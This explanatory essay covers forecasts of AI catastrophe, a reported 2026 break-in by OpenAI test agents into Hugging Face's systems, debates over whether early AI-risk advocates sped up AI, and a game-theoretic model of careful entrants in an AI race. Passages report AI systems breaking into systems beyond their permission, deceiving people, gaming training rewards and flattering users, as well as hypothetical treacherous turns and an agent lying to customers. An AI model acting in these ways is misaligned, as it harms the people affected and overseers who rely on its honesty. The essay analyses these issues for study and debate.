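Shah's estimate became the best known. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gives an extremely rough 90% chance that AI won't cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from "current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the distant future, many of whom work on AI risk). Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention, a broader claim because AI could be unsafe in other ways. Shah was estimating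 what would happen if the group did nothing more, so his figure doesn't apply to a world in which it had never existed.

Rohin Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones. He thought researchers would then correct the cause, since human extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. He gave the example of fairness, where researchers produced a large body of work once people noticed that AI systems were unfair, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. Shah knew that others expected developers to hide the symptom and carry on, and said he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his. One reader of the summary Shah wrote for his newsletter disagreed with him, describing a strong habit in machine learning of trying random fixes until something seems to work.

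Much of Shah's optimism depended on progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, though with far less confidence. Combined with a total risk of 10%, this implies he gave a sudden jump at most one chance in seven, because 1/7 × 70% = 10%.

Christiano guessed that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. On those numbers, incentives would deal with most of the danger and the group could halve the rest. He reasoned partly that if many things each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, hardly any would be left. Readers objected that this is a reason to direct our efforts a certain way, not evidence of what is likely. A man falling from a tall building can reasonably plan for the case where there is a net below him, but that doesn't make a net more likely.

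Hanson thought that human-level AI was probably centuries away and that about a hundred people should keep an eye on the problem. That timescale is much harder to defend now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed. He expected researchers to solve it eventually, but thought the field was paying too little attention to safety, so a few extra people might make a large difference.

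Some of them said in advance what would make them more worried. Christiano mainly named evidence from more powerful systems, such as future AIs becoming deceptive, or an AI behaving well until it saw an opening and then turning on its overseers without causing a catastrophe. Gleave named arms-race dynamics and firmer evidence that training can produce systems with goals of their own. In November 2025, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) described AI systems that deceived people, gamed their training rewards and flattered users so badly that developers had to withdraw some of them. He argued that we are only as safe as the least safe model. If so, customers who insist on a reliable product protect themselves from its faults but are still exposed to the faults of other models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, Gleave is still cautiously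 optimistic, but he relies on several layers of defence.

Christiano has moved furthest. He told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that failing to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, these figures imply a risk of nearly 6% a year over the following two, so he expects the danger to grow. His old estimates measured lost value over the whole future, so they aren't directly comparable. The new ones also describe a world where the worried group is hard at work, and the risk could be higher if it did nothing.

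Shah still held this view in December 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible, but doesn't expect it by default. Developers might train AI on tasks that last a week or a month, not a year. A system that learns to cheat under such training should learn to get a high score by the end of the task, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He thinks many apparent cases of scheming are closer to role-play. But the good behaviour of today's systems doesn't reassure him much either, because the problems that worry him will arise when AI becomes too capable for people to check. Methods that people develop before AI can take over will have to keep working once it can.

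Shah now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, so when he predicts that people will see problems coming and act on them, those people include him and his team. If worried researchers inside companies count as part of the ordinary response, his optimistic forecast includes the group's work and doesn't describe a world without it. His 2019 argument that companies wouldn't race recklessly, since each would gain only a little power and risk extinction, has a similar problem. He said he would worry more if people still disagreed about whether the danger was real when powerful AI arrived. Somebody has to persuade them, which is much of what the worried group does.

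### What followed the break-in of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. So a serious failure came before AI was capable of a fatal one, as Shah had predicted. It was not yet clear whether anyone would fix the cause.

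Hugging Face had an ordinary reason to complain about the break-in, and it did so publicly. According to *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the world might never have learned of the incident otherwise, because OpenAI disclosed things only when outsiders forced it to. That is the judgement of one alarmed writer, and a company may also say little because it hasn't yet worked out what happened. But another victim might have lacked the skill to notice the break-in, or been too embarrassed to disclose it.

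OpenAI then invited researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate on its premises. They informed the response but did not prompt it. Shah thinks this kind of detailed outside scrutiny is among the most useful things the public could ask of AI companies, but he is unsure whether the political climate allows it as a regular practice.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that a reader quoted in the discussion of Christiano's statement. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's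 authority.

This is firmer than a promise, but the government obtained it before the break-in, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training AI systems and using them internally, not from releasing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not by itself have stopped them. The appointment also limits Christiano's work for the US government. He is a senior adviser at its centre for AI standards, and he will now recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. Unless someone equally good takes over that work, the government's loss partly offsets his impact on the board.

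The incident also reached national politics. Readers of Christiano's statement mention front-page New York Times stories about rogue AI and Senator Bernie Sanders's announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill was far from becoming law, and Sanders was starting from an unfavourable position. Earlier that year, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions.

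No court ordered any of these steps, and none of those taken since July created a new legal duty. OpenAI chose to invite the investigators and to appoint Christiano. Shah's comments on earlier company promises suggest that companies can reverse such voluntary steps. Anthropic repeatedly used the word "commit" in the first version of its safety policy, weakened the language in later versions, and mostly dropped the term in the third. Shah thinks Anthropic was right to make the earlier changes, because the best safety methods keep changing, but he also says that a company that wants to get out of a public commitment will simply do so.

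All this happened while the worried group was at work, so even an excellent response would not have shown what incentives can achieve alone. A poor response is more informative, because if companies and governments did too little while METR, Redwood and Christiano were involved, they would probably have done less without them, unless the group's work was counterproductive. Hanson feared in 2019 that overconfident fans would raise false alarms until nobody listened. Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash and helped to polarise the issue. If they are right, governments might have acted sooner with fewer warnings, although neither identifies a law that the alarmists prevented.

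Two months is also a short time to judge a political system. The case for relying on incentives would strengthen if customers left a developer after an accident or legislators required outside audits, and weaken if the same kind of failure recurred after the company said it had fixed the cause.

How long people can safely wait for such evidence depends on how fast AI improves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has noticed that people's views on AI risk vary with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology (*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*). Christiano thinks that the first six months after AI research becomes fully automatic could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so. If AI improves gradually, as Shah expected in 2019, a legislature that takes two years to respond to an accident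 would do well enough. If Christiano is right, its law could arrive after people had already lost control.

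## Did the people who worried early change the history of AI?

We know a good deal about what the worried group did in the past, though nobody can yet check a forecast of what would happen if it stopped work now. The early AI-risk community (the researchers, writers and donors who worried before about 2015 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe) was small and had little money, but its members knew the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of them later helped found Anthropic.

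Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that no group has done more than those who worried about AI risk to speed up the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Torres thinks there probably wouldn't be a race without them. Some sceptics in online debates in 2026 thought the community had hardly changed anything. They argued that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies would have had commercial reasons to study their systems' faults anyway. The two criticisms can't both be entirely right, because starting the race would have been a large change.

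### How to test a history that never happened

A good guess about what would have happened without the community changes as little of the past as possible. To find out whether an introduction between two people mattered, for example, we should remove only the introduction and leave both people with the same ambitions and money. If we also remove everyone they later influenced, we have to make many more guesses, any of which could be wrong.

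We can also ask who else was close, as Leibniz was with calculus. Where rivals later reproduced a result, we can measure how long they took. The first team probably affected the timing a great deal if rivals took ten years, but hardly at all if they took a month.

The lag is only a rough guide. Rivals usually have an example to follow, as DeepSeek did with o1, and would have taken longer without one. But a rival that was nearly finished may have slowed down once it could no longer be first.

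### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and had posted to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of how the founders found their funding. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

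According to *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2010 Thiel's firm paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to Blockworks, a financial news company that also draws on Mallaby. Business Insider puts the investment at about $2.25 million, and Torres puts it at $1.85 million.

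The introduction looks easier to replace than the money. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned a remark about bishops and knights because he knew Thiel loved chess. Someone that determined would probably have found another way to reach Thiel. Finding another investor would have been harder. According to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by a start-up investor, almost everyone Hassabis approached turned him down, and the company had no product. He probably would not have sold nearly half of it for $2.3 million if he had received a better offer.

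It is less clear that Thiel's money came from worry about AI. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and, to the reviewer's surprise, too mainstream for him. Little more than a year later, Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted to buy it. Google succeeded, although Facebook had offered more. If Thiel had refused in 2010, the founders might have given up, or they might have kept trying and found other backers within two or three years.

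Torres says that money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI, played a crucial role in starting the AI race. But Tallinn's part in DeepMind was small. In a comment in the thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he stayed out of the first funding round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

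DeepMind also did less than OpenAI to start the boom in language models. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much AI would improve with scale, and fell behind for a while. It may have affected the race more by prompting the creation of a rival, since Musk co-founded OpenAI after failing to buy DeepMind. Sam Altman, another OpenAI co-founder, has written that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was partly teasing him, as Torres points out, so the remark is weak evidence of how much influence Yudkowsky had.

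### Bostrom's book

In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy them. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August. Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015, and he and Musk started OpenAI that December.

The book may not have been a cause, even though the order of events makes it look like one. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, so he must already have been worried before the book came out. Altman had other sources too, if we take his remark about Yudkowsky seriously. Without the book, both men would probably still have worried about AI, and OpenAI might well still exist.

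Meeting Bostrom didn't always change what people did. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

The wider movement may have had more effect on people choosing a career. In 2015 Bostrom and Musk were on the main panel of a conference for effective altruists. Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy PhD, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, both attended. Neither worked full time on AI safety yet. Askell went on to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. They might have ended up in AI anyway as the industry grew, but it seems less likely that both would have chosen safety if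 nobody around them had been discussing it. Other people at the conference may have changed nothing afterwards, and we hear less about them.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that the second gives its outputs high scores.

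RLHF helped turn language models, which otherwise mostly continue whatever text they receive, into chatbots that follow instructions. Safety researchers did much of the work. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start. One early experiment taught a simulated figure to do backflips. By 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, had applied the method to language models, and colleagues later adapted it for OpenAI's products.

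In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would take an interest in the harder problems it leaves unsolved. One of those is that a system can learn to do things that look good to its judges but aren't. He thinks it is hard to study such failures, or to convince others that they matter, before somebody has built the basic version.

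He also makes what he calls a wild guess at the harm. He thinks his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimates that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

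Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments that the harm was much larger. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited at least half of that to RLHF. He added that apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other company focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of Sparrow's senior researchers, so Sparrow isn't evidence that anyone outside the safety community would have built such a system.

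Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the time GPT-4 appeared, if not before. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without anyone urging him to. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have refused to use RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed up the AI race.

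Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than they had thought. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total. Christiano readily accepted that. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, partly because he thought each dollar of the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF alone sped up AGI by four to eight weeks.

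Two comparisons have been used to judge how much RLHF itself contributed. Christiano saw only modest differences between text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and its predecessor. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI seems to have trained the predecessor on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so the comparison leaves out some of what human feedback adds. The second comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was notoriously aggressive towards users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF, although he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

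Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more profitable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science. He is right about that, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, so we can't dismiss the harm because others would have developed RLHF anyway and still count the benefit in full. If his work brought RLHF forward by two years, researchers could study its failures that much sooner, and companies could also sell better chatbots that much sooner.

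Christiano is most convinced by the objection that he could have waited. The more ambitious methods he hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. By the time such models existed, other people would have been doing RLHF, and in the meantime he could have worked on something that suited smaller models.

### How far ahead was GPT-3?

Christiano thinks critics have a better case against the safety-minded people who helped train large language models than against RLHF. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, made that case at length in 2025. His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Amodei was one of the project's leaders. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

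Ellen relies heavily on the reporting of the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so research on human feedback was one reason to build bigger models. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI ten thousand of the best chips available, and Amodei wanted to use them all at once, though some of his colleagues preferred to increase computing power more gradually. In January 2020, he and several future founders of Anthropic published a paper showing how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. Ellen argues that this drew competitors' attention to the value of scaling.

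Other people at OpenAI wanted to scale up too, as Ellen acknowledges. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was keen to test the idea, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT model, wasn't motivated by safety. If Amodei's circle had refused to take part, OpenAI might still have built something like GPT-3, perhaps later or smaller.

Developers outside OpenAI took between one and two years to announce a model of similar size:

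| Developer | Model | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | PanGu-α | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | August 2021 | 15 |
| DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |
| Google | PaLM | 540 billion | April 2022 | 23 |
| Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022 | 24 |

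Size is only a rough guide to ability, and the first two models worked mainly in Chinese and Korean. The first English model on the list came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, after fifteen months.

Some of these companies were closer behind than their announcement dates suggest. DeepMind finished training Gopher about a year before announcing it, so its real lag was around seven months. But DeepMind's progress depended partly on OpenAI. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of large language models, and GPT-3's results then led the company to put more resources into them. Without the safety community, Irving's memo would not have been written either.

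All six developers also had GPT-3 as proof that such a model was worth building. We can guess how long they would have taken without it from the models they were building before May 2020. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, so the largest model outside OpenAI had doubled in size in six months. At that rate, it would have reached 175 billion parameters around October 2021, about seventeen months after GPT-3. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both came after OpenAI's GPT-2, which Amodei's team had also worked on. Still, this estimate is close to the fifteen months AI21 Labs took.

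A delay of one to two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2. Ellen's guess is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That guess is about the whole company, so the lag after one model doesn't refute it. Hao found that companies and investors in Silicon Valley and China committed very large sums to scaling only after ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use it. Other developers might have built a model like GPT-3 and not released it.

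At least one other company was close to a product like ChatGPT. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Both companies had roots in the community worried about AI risk, so their race supports Torres's charge, although a rumour about Google might have had the same effect.

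### A history without the worriers

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, thinks critics like these compare the real world with the wrong alternative. They assume that without the community, AI would have developed more slowly and people would have paid just as much attention to safety. In 2025 he wrote an alternate history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

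In this story, cloud computing companies quietly introduce weak language models in 2021 as another business service. They see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, and leave customers to deal with bad outputs. By 2025, accidents are happening. A telephone company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has visited and found nothing wrong. Businesses respond by adding monitoring dashboards, and nobody calls for a pause.

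Meanwhile chips keep getting better. When the big companies finally discover how much scaling helps, they can scale up quickly, and a model the size of GPT-4 costs them millions of dollars instead of a hundred million. By 2028 AI has roughly caught up with the fast timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. People start to treat safety as urgent, but by then it is probably too late.

The story depends on what AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If chips improve while developers use few of them, a later developer can make a sudden leap. Christiano uses the same argument to defend his own work. He would rather the first dangerous systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a higher cost leaves less room for a sudden leap. He also expects most useful safety research to happen once people can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he thinks a delay years before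 then is worth little.

Ellen replies that using more chips makes companies produce more of them. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia raised production to meet demand. Anyone in a race could also use the overhang as an excuse to go faster. The disagreement is largely about how much of the progress in chips would have happened without the AI boom. Manheim's sudden leap is plausible if video games and cryptocurrency would have paid for most of that progress, but if AI companies paid for most of it, a slower start would have slowed chip progress too.

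Manheim's story also changes more of history than it needs to. European regulators push the maker of the most advanced chip-making machines into licensing its technology to other firms, which later lets everyone expand production quickly. That has little to do with whether Yudkowsky wrote about AI, but it makes the late surge much faster. One reader suspected that the story needed more than one such change.

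Another reader expected a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom to look much like ours in 2025. Different people and companies would be in the lead, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, and fewer people would be thinking about doom or alignment. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy classes, the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was predicting when computers would overtake people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions sped up deals that other people would have made in some form anyway.

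Manheim answers that his critic treats technology as predetermined. He doubts that Microsoft and Facebook would have chosen to focus on language models if they had been in the lead. Companies whose founders worried about safety still behave very differently from those whose founders didn't, which suggests to him that the founders mattered. But he says that none of his story is evidence. He offers it as a warning against the usual picture of a world where AI developed more slowly and just as carefully, which he considers equally fictitious.

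### Whether the effect was good or bad

We know who introduced Hassabis to Thiel, roughly what Thiel paid, and who developed RLHF. The lag after GPT-3 is also some evidence that OpenAI's work sped up AI by a year or two, though how much of that is due to the worried community depends on what OpenAI would have done without Amodei's circle. To judge whether the community made the world safer, we would also need to know how much the lost time mattered and how much less careful AI developers would have been if nobody had worried early.

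There is little evidence that the people who worried early made AI development more careful. In the 2026 debates, defenders pointed to government safety institutes, organisations such as METR and the many people the community had trained. This didn't answer the sceptic, who had asked whether any of it had reduced the danger and whether it would have happened anyway. One defender conceded that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could claim to have prevented one. Microsoft's handling of its Sydney chatbot gives the sceptic some support. The company quickly restrained Sydney after users complained, which suggests that ordinary embarrassment is enough to make a company fix faults everyone can see, but doesn't show who would have looked for hidden ones.

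Even if the community sped up AI before 2020, a new recruit might not do so today. Some participants in the debates argued that safety researchers had a large effect in those years because hardly anyone else took AGI seriously. Now that every large AI company does, they argued, one more person who hears about the danger and joins the field should speed it up much less. Others replied that most researchers who talk about AGI today are following fashion, and that the people who think hardest about where AI is going still do the most to show others how to get there.

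## Is it better to build powerful AI carefully than to leave it to others?

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as careful entrants, developers that join the competition because they expect to be safer than those already in it. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. Our entry won't make the others more dangerous.

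If all three premises are true, joining lowers the risk. The last is often left unstated, but the argument depends on it, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still leave the world worse off if its arrival makes them careless enough. For now, we assume that somebody will build powerful AI in any case and consider the other two premises.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. A month later he suggested a board of five, including himself,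 Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases.

Altman doesn't discuss in his email how Google would react. Greg Brockman, another founder, touched on this in November 2015, when he told Musk he hoped they could enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. He wanted people to talk about humanity winning, rather than any one company, so he expected the group to calm the race. OpenAI began that December as a nonprofit, as Musk confirmed in testimony reported by PBS.

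In 2021, seven of OpenAI's leaders, including Dario Amodei, left to start Anthropic. In the constitution it published in 2026 to guide its Claude models, Anthropic describes itself as a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Anthropic had also argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety research can only be done on the most capable models, a reason Altman's email doesn't give. On that view, a careful developer could do good even without winning, provided that other developers use what it learns.

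In 2015, Altman proposed OpenAI as a careful alternative to Google. By 2021, OpenAI was one of the developers Anthropic didn't want to leave AI to. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The argument that justified one new company could justify the next, since each founder could regard the previous careful entrant as careless. Google is still building AI, so the new companies have added to the number of developers without replacing the one they were worried about.

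### What the trial brought out

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep the organisation a nonprofit. The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), the judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, but the witnesses still said a lot about why they had started the company.

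Some evidence supports the founders' account. Documents filed before the trial indicate that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies run by Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that he wanted a "counterpoint". According to Fortune (2026), he traced the whole story to a quarrel in which Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds.

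The founders soon suspected each other of the same ambitions they feared in Google. Altman testified that they hadn't wanted any one person to control AGI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that when Musk's co-founders asked him what would happen to his control after he died, he said it might pass to his children. In 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Yet that autumn they proposed a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a bare majority and they would each hold 11%, according to Local News Matters.

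Brockman also told the jury that in his farewell to the staff in February 2018, Musk allegedly said he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because there was no purpose in the "sheep" dictating safety if the "wolves" didn't. eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* reports that Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth $30 billion, so he isn't a neutral witness. Musk isn't neutral either, and the judge remarked that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

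The 2015 emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony because they were not written for a jury. They suggest that the founders were worried about safety and also wanted to be in charge. Those motives are hard to separate, because anyone who sincerely believes he is safer than his rivals has a reason to want control.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether the founders were sincere, and even proof that they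 were wouldn't show how their rivals responded to them.

### A race in which care costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of that response two years before Altman's email. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

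A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows how capable any of them is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The price is an extra risk of disaster, ε, but the team only runs that risk if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

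**s = μ / (e × n),**

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each one is less likely to win, so it expects to bear less of the risk it creates. Enmity between teams raises the danger because losing to a rival is then worse. A larger μ gives skill more weight in deciding the race, which lowers the danger because a team then gains little by skimping on safety.

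Knowledge can raise the risk. When two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, the chance of disaster is 67%, up from the 50% in the table. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams are the ones tempted to take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. At enmity ½ and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. At μ = 1, where cutting corners helps a team more, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

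All the teams in this model have the same values, so we have to add a careful entrant ourselves. Suppose two fully hostile teams compete with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and one credibly commits to total safety. This gives its rival a head start, so the rival can be more careful. The rival's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, at which it wins two races in three. The chance of disaster is then about 12%, compared with 50% when both teams compromise on safety.

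This encouraging result depends on the careful team taking a place that a careless one would otherwise have filled. In the model, a team with no rival has no reason to take risks. Adding a second team, even a perfectly careful one, raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12%, though the second team never causes a disaster itself. To apply the model to OpenAI, we would need to know whether Google would otherwise have faced another serious rival.

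### How often the careful company must win

The trade-off is easier to see with invented risks. Suppose the leading developer carries a 10% risk of disaster if nobody challenges it. When a careful entrant arrives, the leader cuts corners and its risk rises to 15%. The entrant's own risk is only 6%. If *p* is the chance that the entrant wins, and only the winner's system matters, the total risk is

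**6p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 9p (in per cent).**

This is below 10 only when *p* is more than 5/9, so the entrant has to win more than five times in nine to do any good, even though it is less than half as dangerous as the company it is racing. An entrant that posed no risk would still have to win more than one time in three.

Whether entering the race lowers the overall risk depends mostly on how the leader reacts, so a founder needs to know more than that her company would be safer. If the leader's risk rises only to 12%, the entrant needs to win more than a third of the time for the overall risk to fall. If it rises to 20%, the entrant needs to win more than five times in seven. If the leader doesn't react, any chance of winning is an improvement.

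The calculation also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. He also thought the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it isn't obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The paper is about countries, but the doubt applies to companies too.

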